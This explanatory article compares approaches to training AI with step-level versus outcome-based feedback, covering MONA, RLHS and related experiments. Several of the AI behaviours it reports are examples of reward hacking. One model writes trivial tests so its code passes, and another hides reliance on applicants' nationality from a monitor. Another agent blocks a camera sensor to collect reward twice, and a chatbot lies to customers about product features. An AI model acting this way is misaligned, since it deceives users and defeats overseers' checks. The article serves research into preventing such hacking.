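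Outcome-based and process-based training produced about the same share of wrong final answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But 19.8% of the outcome-based model's correct answers came from solutions with a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the process-based model. When a second model helped choose the best of 96 attempts, these rates fell to 12.4% and 4.4%. The faulty-step rates are rough because the human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

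Uesato and colleagues expected a bigger difference outside mathematics. A wrong step in a math problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also encourages sound reasoning. But an assistant can raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. If people rate each action separately, the assistant might still shift their preferences, but the shift would not improve the score of the action that caused it. The researchers described Uesato's 2020 decoupling algorithm as a particularly pure version of this kind of feedback.

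They also noted that someone rating a single step may just defer to an evaluation of where it leads. Feedback on steps can then still depend on outcomes, much as in hindsight creep.

### MONA

Even when steps are rated separately, a model still has an incentive to manipulate if training credits each step with the rewards that follow it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that withholds this credit. Their paper cites Uesato's 2020 and 2022 papers, though not his post, and thanks him for conversations about process supervision. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah announced the work in a blog post also titled *MONA*, where a co-author commented that the idea had reached the team through Christiano and Uesato.

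The method targets reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It deals only with multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps that are not enough on their own. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

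where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The sum credits the action with every later reward it makes possible, including rewards that depend on a camera the agent has just blocked. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the sum. The agent maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can listen to the agent's explanation or spend weeks on research, but must not check what the action actually led to.

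The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer understands in advance why each step is useful, but it will not learn plans that work well for reasons nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and top players at first thought was a blunder. Uesato had accepted a similar limitation when he suggested using the predictor only for well-scoped observables.

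MONA does not stop the agent from deceiving the overseer about the action under review. An analysis of the agent's incentives shows that it gains nothing from influencing later states or rewards, but it still gains from making its current action look good. For example, MONA does not prevent a chatbot from flattering its users, because the chatbot can do so in a single reply.

### Three environments

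Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps. The first two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

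In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher without triggering the monitor, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application.

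The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and collect the reward twice. Ordinary training produced this sensor tampering, but MONA did not. MONA also corrected an agent that initially blocked the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

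The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already behaved as intended. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when the overseer has good foresight, but not whether human overseers have it. When the approval was very noisy, the agent often failed at the task unless training also counted rewards several steps ahead. Counting too many steps, however, brought the tampering back.

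### When approval depends on consequences

The result that matters most for Uesato's argument came from changing the source of approval in the loan environment. In the main experiment, a language model rated each summary for references to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues instead played the episode out. A frozen model, which did not learn during training, read the summary and made a loan decision, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval.

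This design was plausible because, under ordinary training, the same agent writes the summary and later makes the decision, so it can learn to write hints that it will know how to use. A frozen model cannot learn to coordinate in this way. Farquhar and colleagues described the design as conceptually related to decoupled approval.

Reward hacking came back anyway. The agent learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model according to the applicant's nationality without stating that nationality, so changing the nationality on an application again changed the outcome. The frozen model did not have to learn anything, because the agent could learn how that model already responded to different summaries.

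Short-sighted training did not help because the approval already included the later reward. A neutral summary could score at most 0.4 on average, while one that led the frozen model to decide by nationality could score up to 1. An agent that maximizes only the current step's reward will still choose the summary with the higher score.

The loan experiment shows why "foresight" and "decoupled", which Uesato had used interchangeably, should be distinguished. The feedback was decoupled in that the agent could not alter the rule that scored the decisions or train the frozen model to cooperate. But the approval depended on the summary's effects, and nobody had to understand in advance why the summary was good. An agent can therefore exploit a flaw in what the judge rewards even when decoupling prevents it from interfering with the judge.

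The result is closer to hindsight creep, although Farquhar and colleagues do not make the comparison. Like the people in Uesato's predicted futures, the frozen model was part of the trajectory, the agent had influenced it, and the approval depended on its response. The experiment did not test the 2020 algorithm, because that algorithm relies on accurate approval and the loan score rewarded discrimination by design.

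Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the human overseer. In the comments on the announcement, a co-author suggested a limited exception for agents that operate a computer, in which the overseer could see the immediate result of each action. The co-author said this would catch simple mistakes and seemed safe.

### Six ways to construct approval

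Farquhar and colleagues listed six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. As approval depends more on outcomes, an agent can find higher rewards, but its strategies may become harder to understand.

| Source of approval | Main limitation or risk |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
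| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result determines approval | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
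| The AI finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary training |
| The AI finishes the task in reality, and the final reward determines approval | This is ordinary training again |

Farquhar and colleagues expected that the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness would often be the right choice, and their main experiments used this kind of approval. They presented the loan experiment with the frozen model as an example of the nudging problem.

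Of the items on MONA's list, the ELK training scheme seems closest to the AI finishing the task in a simulator, with the outcome predictor as the simulator, though this is an interpretation. Uesato counts the scheme as foresight, but it is near the unsafe end of MONA's list because the judge looks at consequences and the plan can be incomprehensible.

The two rankings differ partly because they assume different things about the judge. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that works even when the overseer cannot detect bad behavior. An honest reporter in the ELK scheme would expose a blocked camera, so looking at predicted consequences is less dangerous there. It is still risky when the judge has all the facts but cannot tell a good future from a bad one, which is the case that worried Uesato. His suggestion to restrict the predictor to well-scoped observables would move the scheme up the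 list, closer to having the overseer work out an action's usefulness themselves.

### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They compared training shopping chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation with training them on ratings given after an outcome is known. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, so the chatbot can raise it by making false promises. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had this resolution when neither did.

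Their remedy is to simulate what happens next. A simulated user decides whether to buy, and a language model acting as a world model works out whether the product meets the user's needs. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the chatbot. If $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation and $\theta$ stands for the user's preferences, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b_z}[EU(s,z;\theta)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[EU(s,z;\theta)].$$

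Here $EU$ is the user's expected utility in world state $s$, $b_z$ is what the user now believes about the world, and $P$ is the world model's estimate of the world. A lie about the television changes $b_z$ and raises the first value, but it does not change $P$ as long as the world model never receives the conversation as input. Even an inaccurate world model therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to lie.

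Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots on feedback from another language model, then tested two of them with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned one of the chatbots about products, and decided whether to buy one. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest option that met the requirement divided by the price paid.

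| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants liked both chatbots equally at first, so the immediate ratings gave no hint that one of them was misleading people.

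This supports Uesato's scheme more than the word "hindsight" suggests, because during training the evaluator rated a predicted outcome rather than an actual one. That is close to Uesato's foresight evaluation of a predicted trajectory. However, the evaluator also considered the conversation, so the chatbot could still influence the evaluator in a way that Uesato would want to prevent.

The experiment could not test manipulation of values because the preferences $\theta$ are the same in both formulas and the researchers told each participant what to look for. As with the paperclip advertisement, the hindsight value would rise too if a chatbot persuaded people to want whatever it was selling and they judged the outcome by their new preferences.

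The terms vary even more in other papers. *Future-as-Label* (2026), for example, uses "Foresight Learning" to mean training a model to predict real events, using their outcomes as feedback. "Foresight" here refers to the model's predictions, although the feedback comes in hindsight.

| Work | Foresight | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato's post | Judging an action before it happens, usually from its predicted trajectory | Judging an action after living through its consequences |
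| Farquhar and colleagues | Judging how useful an action seems without checking where it leads | Judging an action by its outcome, even a simulated one |
| Liang and colleagues | Rating advice by what the user expects to happen | Rating advice after seeing an outcome, usually simulated |

In their paper, Farquhar and colleagues replied that the problem *RLHS* addresses is single-step reward hacking, and they cited their loan experiment as an example of hindsight feedback failing. They thought it would be safer to use foresight feedback for future superhuman models and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers AI assistance.

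The two results are compatible because the experiments scored outcomes differently. In the shopping study, a cheap product that met the requirement was good by definition, so showing the evaluator more of the consequences improved the feedback. Tying approval to consequences made the feedback worse in the loan experiment because decisions based on nationality scored higher there. Both results fit a rule of thumb that Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2022, that outcome-based feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. People's later satisfaction is not a reliable and complete measure if an AI can change their values.

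### A learned judge

MONA's results in Camera Dropbox relied on approval derived from an ideal policy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing that approval with a learned judge. For comparison, Heath took figures from the data released with MONA instead of repeating the full training runs. In those data, the ordinary agent tampered with the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

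Heath's judge consisted of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that the agent would do the task properly, and the other estimated the probability that it would tamper. The approval score was the first probability minus the second. In the best run the agent never tampered, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and failed at the task in most episodes.

Heath's pilot was very small, with runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and only one run for most configurations. Heath acknowledged that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to tamper, and that longer training might produce either competence or tampering. Training the judge to recognize tampering also required examples that someone had already identified as tampering, an advantage MONA is meant to do without. Heath left approval based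 on simulated outcomes, the kind closest to the ELK scheme, for future work.
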